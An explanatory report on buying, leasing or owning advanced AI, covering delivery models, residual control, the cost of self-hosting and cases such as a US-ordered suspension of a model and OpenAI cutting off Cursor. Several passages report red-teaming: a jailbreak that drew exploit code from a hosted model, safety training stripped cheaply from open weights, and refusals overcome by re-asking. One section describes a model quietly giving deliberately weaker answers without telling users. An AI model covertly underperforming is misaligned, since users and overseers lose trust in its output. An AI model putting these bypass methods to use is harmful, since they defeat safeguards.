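# Buying, leasing or owning advanced AI: who gains control and where power concentrates

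## What does it mean to buy, lease or own an AI capability?

People and organisations can get access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. A person may pay a monthly fee for a chat program, a company may connect its software to a model that another firm runs, and a government may install a model in a building with no outside connection. A few organisations train their own models. Each arrangement divides the power to use, inspect, change and stop the system differently between customer and supplier.

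The model is at the centre of all of them. A developer trains it by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until it handles text, images or other material well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most users have no copy and instead use hosted access, in which the supplier or its cloud partner runs the model and the customer sends it requests. This is a lease, a time-limited right to use something the supplier still owns, even though people say they have "bought" the service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction when it describes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as selling governments access to AI capabilities rather than ownership of them.

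### The layers of an AI capability

Engineers call the layers of a working AI system the "stack", which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines as the hardware and software components that together make up a complete system. The bottom layer is the chips, which firms such as Nvidia and AMD design and TSMC manufactures. Data centres house, power and cool them. Chips and data centres together are called "compute". The cloud is the software layer through which companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing, storage and networking. The next layer is the weights, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral produce. A hosted service runs the weights in a program that takes in requests, applies filters and sends back answers. The application is the part a person sees, such as a chat window or a search box for tax officers.

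Different firms may supply each layer, or one firm may supply most of them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, identifying about 9,700 organisations. They call the result a network rather than a chain because a cloud company may also train models and sell applications, so it can be a firm's supplier in one deal and its customer in another. The map is most detailed around the large developers where the search began, and it omits private deals.

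A user can own some layers of an AI system and lease others. Suppose a tax ministry wants an assistant to answer its officers' questions about case files. The ministry owns the files but leases the model from a developer abroad, and the model runs in a foreign company's cloud. Moving the servers to the ministry's own capital might not put the data beyond the reach of foreign law. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) recounts a warning from the Government of Canada that foreign law may still apply to data in a cloud wherever the servers are. The ministry could instead look for a local operator. In France, the defence and technology group Thales owns the majority of S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology, so a French firm controls a service built on an American product.

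*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that losing control of one layer limits what the user can do at the layers above, even if those layers are sound. The ministry fully owns its files, but that ownership would not keep the assistant running if the cloud company closed the account.

### The delivery models

A delivery model is the way a customer gets to use an AI capability. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Her scale covers the choices a developer makes about its own model. A customer has more options, because it can also train a model or buy the company that trains it.

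The most limited arrangement is a consumer subscription. The customer types into the supplier's website or app and reads the answer, and can do little that the interface's designers did not plan for. An application programming interface (API) lets the customer's own software send requests, so a bank can build the model into its fraud desk. Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. The supplier can track activity, cap requests and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with introducing the term "structured access" for this approach. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) write in *OML* that the model's owner can filter what goes in, modify what comes out or replace the model without the user's consent. They are promoting their own distribution scheme and have a reason to criticise existing ones,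 but on this point their description fits how an API works.

Access through a cloud marketplace brings in a third party. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's marketplace for models, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that AWS alone operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they see neither customers' prompts nor the logs, according to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock documentation. Customers are still subject to the developer's conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are available only to customers who let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them. A customer whose account forbids retention gets an error message. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own usage policy and the developer's (the rules on what the model may be used for),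 according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. All of this is AWS's account of its own practice.

With a dedicated or disconnected instance, the supplier sets machines apart for one customer, often on the customer's premises. Google sells both kinds through *Google Distributed Cloud*. One version runs Google's Gemini models on Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre. Another is "air-gapped", with no link to outside networks; Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the product, says it runs on purpose-built hardware supplied by Google. Even when the machines are on its premises, the customer has acquired a working service, not a set of weights it can use as it likes. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated such systems are, and about whether European defence agencies that rely on American cloud companies remain exposed to a remote shutdown.

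Licensed weights go further, because the developer installs a copy of a closed model in the customer's environment under contract. OpenAI did this with its o3 model at a US national laboratory. Replicated's *OpenAI and the future of self hosted software*, a blog post by a company with a commercial interest in such installations, reports that engineers carried the weights into the facility by hand and installed them on the laboratory's supercomputer. The contract still limits what the customer may do, but those limits are harder for the developer to enforce on a file than on a hosted service. Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them within 12 days.

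Open weights are weights that anyone may download, usually under a public licence. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Many people call these "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable models, whose developers may hold back the training data and other components, from fully open ones, whose developers publish everything. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, is fully open. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloads the weights also needs computing infrastructure to serve them, and a large model will not run on an ordinary office computer.

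An organisation that trains its own model doesn't depend on a model supplier, but it still needs chips and probably another company's cloud service. Meinhardt and colleagues judge this route unfeasible for most countries that want frontier performance, because of the resources and skill it takes. The last option is to own the developer, by founding it, buying it or holding enough shares to direct it. A minority stake may bring a return and some influence without the power to direct the developer.

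Procurement, which is easily confused with ownership, is the process of acquiring any of these. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 2* (2026) defines acquisition as obtaining supplies or services by contract "through purchase or lease". The term covers the whole process, from establishing a need and choosing a supplier to paying and administering the contract. An agency that completes it may own a server, hold a one-year licence or have only a login.

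### Six powers

The powers a customer gains are easiest to understand separately. "Inspect" means examining how the system works, beyond reading its answers. "Pass on" means giving the model itself to someone else. "Switch off" means stopping the model, not just ceasing to use it. The entries describe the usual position, which a particular contract can change.

| Delivery model | Use | Inspect | Alter | Pass on | Keep running against the supplier's wish | Switch off |
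|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | Through the supplier's app | Answers only | Settings and instructions | No | No | Own use only |
| Direct programming interface | Inside the customer's software | Answers, with tests in bulk | Instructions; fine-tuning where offered | No, only products built on it | No | Own use only |
| Cloud marketplace | Inside the customer's software, on the cloud's and the developer's terms | Answers, with tests in bulk | Instructions; fine-tuning where offered | No, only products built on it | No | Own use only |
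| Dedicated or disconnected instance | On machines set apart for the customer | Answers, logs and traffic; rarely weights | Settings and connected data | No | For a time, if disconnected | The instance |
| Licensed weights | On the customer's machines, within the contract | Weights, if the contract and any encryption allow | If the contract allows | No | Technically yes, in breach of contract | The customer's copy |
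| Open weights | On any adequate machine, within the licence | Weights; often not the training data | Yes | Yes, on the licence's terms | Yes | The customer's copy only |
| Self-trained model | Yes | Everything, including training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, while chips and cloud last | Every copy it has kept to itself |
| Ownership of the developer | Yes | Everything the developer holds | Yes, through management | Yes | The owner directs the supplier | The hosted service for every customer, but not released weights |

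Of the options listed, getting the weights adds the most to the customer's power, because a supplier that wants the customer to stop using the model must then go to court instead of closing an account. A marketplace gives the customer hardly any more power than a direct interface does; the main gain is that the developer no longer sees the customer's data. The power to switch a model off also matters to everyone else, because a supplier can stop a hosted model for all its customers in an afternoon, but nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

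### Control, oversight, accountability and concentration

Control over a system is the power to decide what it does, who may use it and whether it runs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* describes the legal side of control as formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, and the practical side as the ability to observe, decide and act. A customer or a state can have one without the other. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government's legal claim over a data centre becomes actual control only if the government has enforcement power, the company cooperates and suitable international agreements exist. No contract covers everything, and the power to decide what it leaves open is called residual control. Under hosted access, much of this power falls to the supplier because the supplier operates the machines.

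Control over a supplier is separate from control over a copy of its model. A university that downloads an open-weight model controls its copy completely but has no say in what the developer builds next. A majority shareholder in the developer may never use the model, yet still decide its price, usage policy and successor. Cen and colleagues accordingly record supplying goods or services to a firm and owning it as different kinds of link. The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally treats two firms as affiliates if one "controls or can control" the other, directly or indirectly, so unexercised power also counts. Governments can hold power over a supplier without owning shares in it. For example, Meinhardt and colleagues report that US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

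Oversight is the ability of a customer, regulator, court or legislature to see what a system does and correct it. It requires access to the system but not ownership, and Solaiman observes that an auditor's access determines what an audit can find. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain, repair and pay for harm. It matters that the party is identifiable because, as Cen and colleagues point out, responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system.

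Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market or an input, measured by their shares. It varies widely by layer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the leading firm's share of frontier model use at 19% and ASML's share of the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines at 100%. Concentration limits a customer's choice of other suppliers. A customer can also be locked in, meaning that it depends on its supplier because leaving would cost more than staying. James Landay, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), compares lock-in to the trouble of changing cable companies, but on the scale of a country's whole AI infrastructure.

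### One hospital, three arrangements

Imagine a hospital's emergency department uses an AI assistant for triage. The assistant reads the intake notes and proposes an urgency level, and a nurse decides. Then the nurses notice that it has begun to rate older patients with chest pain too low.

If the hospital uses a direct programming interface, a likely cause is a new version of the supplier's model. The staff can resend the same hundred notes to show that the ratings have shifted. They can also reword the instructions, complain, or stop using the assistant that evening. But they cannot look inside the model to find the cause, and they cannot go back to the old version if the supplier has retired it.

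Suppose instead that the assistant runs on a disconnected instance in the hospital. Patient notes stay in the building, and a new version runs only when somebody installs it, so the hospital can test it on old cases first and delay the update if the results look bad. If the fault is in the weights, the hospital must still wait for the supplier to fix it. It can keep using the version it trusts for a while, probably until the hardware needs repair or the software licence needs renewing.

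With open weights, the model changes only when the hospital changes it, so the staff would first look for the cause of a problem in their own work, such as a fine-tuning run or a redesigned intake form that the assistant reads badly. They can compare the current copy with last year's, retrain it on their own chest-pain cases, and keep the old copy for as long as they have machines to run it. The developer hasn't promised any help and may not know that the hospital exists, so the hospital needs its own machines, engineers who understand them, and someone on duty at all hours in case the assistant stops responding.

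## When a model is leased as a hosted service, who controls it?

A hospital that rents its triage assistant usually can't refuse a new version, because the supplier runs the machines that process every request. The supplier can also intervene at several points before an answer goes back. Suppose, for example, that a small firm sells a tool for finding mistakes in other companies' software. The tool sends a shop's payment program to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a request to find the error that charges some buyers twice.

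### What the supplier can do to one request

The request carries a key that identifies the firm's account. The supplier made its first decision when it opened that account, and it may have asked who the firm was and what it planned to build. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI handled this for its language model GPT-3. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. A usage policy like this determines what the firm may ask for before the model reads any request. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of policy.

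Next, Fable 5's filter reads the request. It consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a harmful cybersecurity task in the request or the answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Our firm is likely to have harmless requests blocked, since a faulty payment program looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or use it to steal. If the classifiers block the request, Anthropic tells the user and passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If they let it through, Fable 5 may still decline, because Anthropic has also trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

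The supplier also keeps records of how the model is used. Fable 5 customers must accept 30-day retention, which lets Anthropic study how people get around the safeguards. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement hurts its relationship with customers.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send. They ration scarce computing power, and Shevlane points out that they also make it harder for a customer to collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Anthropic also uses them commercially. In July 2026, it let subscribers on several paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for one week, and after that they needed usage credits.

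The firm gets its answer, but it has no guarantee that the same request will be handled the same way next month. The supplier can tighten the filter, change the model's weights while keeping its name, or retire the version. It can also suspend the account, which stops the tool for every shop that uses it.

### What the customer can do in return

The customer's simplest protection is to fix the version of the model it uses. Suppliers often let customers specify a dated version by name, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. This works only until the supplier retires that version, and the supplier can still change the filters in front of the model.

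The contract sets how much notice the supplier must give, and a large customer can negotiate more than a small one. Data retention is harder to negotiate when the supplier makes it a condition of access, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

A firm that leases a hosted model can audit it from the outside by resending old requests, as a hospital could with past intake notes, but this won't show why the answers have changed. Cheng and colleagues object that users of closed services cannot verify how the model behaves. Shevlane suggests a partial remedy, in which an outside researcher sends the developer an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer has to agree to the arrangement.

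Keeping a second supplier gives the most protection because it is the only one of these measures that still works after the first supplier closes the account. The customer has to test every change on both models and rewrite instructions for the second, which behaves differently. Many customers put off this work until they need to switch.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out?

Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind our firm's tool. The new version is better at finding errors, but it adds an explanation to each answer, and the tool crashes because it can only read a bare list of line numbers. The supplier kept its contractual promise to make the service available nearly all the time, but nobody thought to specify whether it must bring back the old version, or for how long.

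In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed a theory of situations like this. They argued that contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every event, or describe every event precisely enough for a court. In their theory, the owner of an asset has residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and they define ownership as having that right. The supplier owns the model, so the supplier decides what happens to the old version.

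Residual control affects how much a firm invests, even before anything goes wrong. The firm spends money on things that are worth most with this particular model, such as tuned instructions and a product built around its answers. If something unforeseen then happens, the firm has to bargain with the supplier over how to continue. It can't recover the money, and it needs the supplier's consent to keep earning from what it built, so it has to give up part of the return. A sensible firm expects this and invests less.

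For example, suppose the firm chooses a level of investment *x*, in millions of dollars, that brings in *x* and costs *x*²/2. If it could keep the whole return, it would choose *x* = 1, spending $500,000 to earn $1 million, for a gain of $500,000. Now suppose the investment is worthless with any other model, and the firm and the supplier split the return equally when they bargain. The firm still pays the whole cost but keeps only *x*/2, so it does best at *x* = 1/2. It spends $125,000 to bring in $500,000, and half of that revenue goes to the supplier. Together, the firm and the supplier gain $375,000, which is $125,000 less than the firm would have gained if it kept the whole return.

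A second supplier leads the firm to invest more, even if it never switches. If a share *s* of the investment would keep its value with a rival's model, the firm could get *sx* by switching, so the two sides bargain only over the rest. The firm's best level of investment then rises to (1 + *s*)/2. If four-fifths of the investment would carry over, the firm invests 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the joint loss shrinks to $5,000.

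Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many people and many assets. They showed that control of an asset gives its owner influence over everyone who needs the asset to be productive, including people with no contract with the owner. The shops that use our firm's tool are in that position, because their payment programs depend partly on a company they've never signed anything with.

Under the theory, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most, which for a frontier model is usually the developer rather than the customer. Whoever lacks residual control invests less, so a developer that needed its customers' permission to change its model would have less reason to spend heavily on improving it. The arithmetic above assumes that the two sides bargain. A supplier with many small customers offers most of them standard terms, and its main restraint is the fear that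 they will complain in public or leave.

### The safety case for keeping the model on the supplier's servers

Preventing misuse is another reason, besides profit, for suppliers to keep this control. Shevlane argues on these grounds for structured access, in which developers let people use a model without giving them its weights. He reasons that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use, so a developer can lend the tool without giving away the information. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

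Developers could try withholding only the dangerous part of the information instead, but Shevlane doubts that this can work. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot called DialoGPT and, worried that it would produce offensive text, released it without the last piece of code needed to make it write. This blocked good and bad uses alike for users who lacked the code, and allowed both for users who found a substitute online. A developer also can't take information back or stop people from passing it on, which is why the supplier loses most of its means of control once it releases the weights.

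A developer that hosts a model on its own servers has two kinds of control over it. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural, such as vetting users. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. Shevlane describes ways to protect a model that runs on the customer's machines, such as encrypting the weights so that they work properly only with a secret key, but he calls this an uphill struggle.

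Shevlane acknowledges that structured access puts power in the hands of developers, who have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets which capabilities. He also questions whether releasing models spreads power at all. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say over how others use it. And the people who benefit most from a widely available technology may be those who are already powerful. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. Workplace surveillance systems similarly help employers, because employees can't use them to monitor their bosses.

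The reply about outside rules is correct but limited, and it implies the main point, that the developer sets the rules alone until someone else does. The handcuffs argument is about people on whom others use the technology, so it has little bearing on a paying customer whose supplier is also a competitor.

Such customers had a specific reason to complain when Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found a paragraph about these limits in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer discloses safety information. When Fable 5 detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of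 traffic.

The criticism came from people who favour open models and from some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. A single setting on Anthropic's servers created both the safety measure and the commercial advantage.

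Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not say it would remove them. Visibility would still help our firm, which could send a request elsewhere if it knew the supplier had weakened the answer. Otherwise it would probably blame its own software.

### Stronger capabilities for vetted users

Suppliers now also use structured access to sell different versions of one model to different people. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

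The arrangement keeps a dangerous skill from most people while letting them use the rest of the model. But it also hinders people with legitimate work who aren't on the list. The classifiers can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker, so Anthropic has them block ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones. Our firm would get better service if Anthropic vetted it as a defender, and so would its larger competitors. Whoever runs the list therefore has some influence over who can compete in security.

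Anthropic doesn't control the list alone. During the events described below, it waited for the US government's approval before restoring access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Shevlane had hoped that governments would take part in decisions like these through published standards, but in June 2026 the US government acted by letter.

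### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

The letter reached Anthropic on June 12, three days after the release. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details.

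Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. According to the law firm Steptoe, US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals affected. It could identify the account behind a request but had no reliable way to check the user's nationality in real time, so its control over who used the models was fairly crude.

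The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business also sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was far too little to justify withdrawing a product. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its list of models is specific enough for others to check the results.

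The company complied while disputing the order. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for tests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

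Customers got back a slightly different service. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is what our imaginary firm does all day. Staying on a fixed model version would not have helped, because the change was in the classifier.

There is little evidence of what customers did in the meantime. Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could fall back on an older one. The advisory firm Gartner told companies not to do so automatically but to decide for each task whether to use a substitute or pause the work, though this advice doesn't show how many did. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged the immediate economic damage limited, since hardly anyone could have built a business on such new models. However, Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing the broadcaster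 TV 2 Denmark, reports that European companies and public authorities had already used them. Grossman and Hart's theory is consistent with limited damage, because customers had invested little money in Fable 5 by June 12. The same order a year later could have cost them much more.

The shutdown alarmed Europeans but had little visible effect on what they bought. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that many European firms still rely on American models and clouds because they offer better performance and scale. Researchers disagreed about the remedy in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't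 compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The trade threats are essential to his proposal because a contract with Anthropic alone would not have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic couldn't promise that its own government wouldn't intervene.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In the Cursor case, the supplier itself, OpenAI, decided to cut off access to its models. Cursor is a popular program for writing software with AI, and it let users choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's developer for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. The purchase closed on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

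Two weeks later, on August 28, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it was because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said it would supply no future models in the meantime.

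Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", tbreak reported. OpenAI had good reason not to be neutral, since it sells a competing coding program called Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as turning access to models into a competitive tool. IDC also noted that developers with their own OpenAI accounts could still connect them to Cursor, so the withdrawal did not cut off every Cursor user.

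OpenAI did not cut off access at the November 12 deadline but extended it without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The agreement gave Grok Build access to OpenAI's newest models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms.

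Those protections fit OpenAI's original explanation, that it feared SpaceX would break the rules, but the reversal also fits a purely commercial one. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either guess. What happened looks like the bargaining in Grossman and Hart's theory. Unlike our small firm, though, SpaceX had rival models of its own and computing power to offer, so OpenAI had something to lose by walking away.

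Notice, suspension and version changes also worked differently in the two cases. Cursor had 76 days' notice because it had negotiated a custom contract that specified when OpenAI could leave. Fable 5's customers had no notice because the government's order took effect immediately. Neither group could count on a particular model. OpenAI kept its existing models running for Cursor but planned to withhold the next ones, while Anthropic restored the same model to its customers with a stricter filter.

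## What changes when the customer holds the model weights?

A customer with its own copy of the weights can count on keeping the same model. Suppose our firm with the bug-finding tool is tired of filters and retired versions, so it downloads GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and runs it on its own servers.

### What the holder gains and the developer loses

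The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, describes the benefits of holding the weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The holder can keep its data private, so the shops' payment code never leaves our firm's machines. The firm pays for computing but owes Z.ai nothing per request. Nobody can change or retire the version it built on, so the instructions it tuned last year still work.

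A customer that holds the weights can also examine the model more closely by measuring what happens inside it as it works. Some of AISI's safety research depends on that access. However, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, which developers often withhold.

Fine-tuning is probably the most useful power for our firm, which has years of past bugs to train on. But Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. The firm now has to do the testing, much of which the supplier would do under hosted access. It also has to watch for new versions and decide whether to install them.

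Z.ai can't see the firm's requests, ban the firm or add a filter, all of which the supplier of a hosted model could do. It can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Each copy of the weights keeps the refusals Z.ai trained into it, but they are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. AISI's testers didn't need to undo the safety training of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

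### Licensed weights and open weights

A licence for a closed model gives the customer fewer of these powers. The developer knows who has the copy and can specify in the contract which machines may hold it, who may log in to them, whether the customer may fine-tune the model, and what happens to the copy when the licence ends. It can't watch each request, but it can demand audits and sue a customer that breaks the terms. It also has good reason to insist on strict security, because one leaked copy would make the weights openly available.

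An open-weight licence applies to anyone who downloads the file. The terms vary between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of Kimi K2.6, by the Chinese developer Moonshot, as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use. Meta's licence for its models prohibited military use, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues conclude from this that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

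This allegation concerns one case and doesn't show that such licences are useless. A bank, for example, has assets and a reputation to protect, so its lawyers will probably insist that it follow the terms. Licences are weakest against the people developers worry about most, who may be anonymous or beyond a court's reach.

### When is it cheaper to run your own copy?

Suppose an organisation that runs its own copy of a model pays *F* dollars a year for machines and staff, plus *c* dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. A hosted service charges *p* dollars per million tokens. For *N* million tokens a year, the organisation pays *F* + *cN* to run its own copy or *pN* to lease, so its own copy is cheaper when *N* is greater than *F*/(*p* − *c*). If *F* is $400,000, *p* is $2 and *c* is $0.40, the break-even point is 250,000 million, or 250 billion, tokens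 a year.

Current prices can be much lower than $2 per million tokens. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens would cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Dividing by 100 gives the prices per million tokens in the table. These prices are probably low because an AI agent resends much of the same text at every step, and suppliers usually discount repeated text. The organisation's own running cost would fall for the same reason, so the table also shows the result for *c* = $0.10.

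| Hosted alternative | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume a year, *c* = $0.40 | Break-even volume a year, *c* = $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $2.00 | 250 billion tokens | 211 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.85 | 889 billion tokens | 533 billion tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.46 | 6.7 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.012 | Never | Never |

If GLM-5.2 is good enough for an organisation that now pays for Opus 4.6, the organisation can lease GLM-5.2 instead of buying servers to run it. Before buying servers on the basis of the second row, it should therefore compare its own costs with the lease price of $0.46. Much of the apparent saving comes from changing models, not from holding the weights. Even with zero running costs, an organisation running DeepSeek V4-Pro on its own servers would need to process about 34 trillion tokens a year to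 break even. Any cloud company may host an unrestricted open model, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the running cost. The price might rise again, but that wouldn't affect an organisation with its own machines.

The fixed cost is also easy to underestimate. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) note in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that a graphics card powerful enough for Meta's first Llama models cost upwards of $1,599 in 2023 and costs about $3,399 now. Suppose the $400,000 consists of $300,000 for two engineers and $100,000 a year for a $400,000 server that lasts four years. If the server's price rose proportionally, the break-even point in the $2 example would rise from 250 billion to 320 billion tokens. If the organisation also had to replace the server after two years, because newer models no longer fit on it, the break-even point would be about 453 billion.

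Idle machines raise the cost further. Spread evenly over a year, 250 billion tokens is about 8,000 tokens a second. If all the work arrives during a 40-hour week, the machines must handle about 33,000 tokens a second and then sit idle for more than three-quarters of the time. A cloud company avoids much of this waste by serving customers with different busy hours. A hospital would also need more than two engineers, because two can't be on call every night of the year.

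Someone who already has the skills can start on a much smaller scale. A $3,399 card used for three years costs $1,133 a year, and in the $2 example it pays for itself at about 2 million tokens a day. The card can hold only a small model, which would also be cheap to lease, but such models improve quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fit on consumer cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. For most organisations, though, the reason to hold weights at these prices is control rather than savings.

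### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones on this scale by an average of four months. They scored 8 points lower, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months.

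The lag in cybersecurity seems to be somewhat longer. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October 2026, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, using its own cyber index.

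These estimates may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

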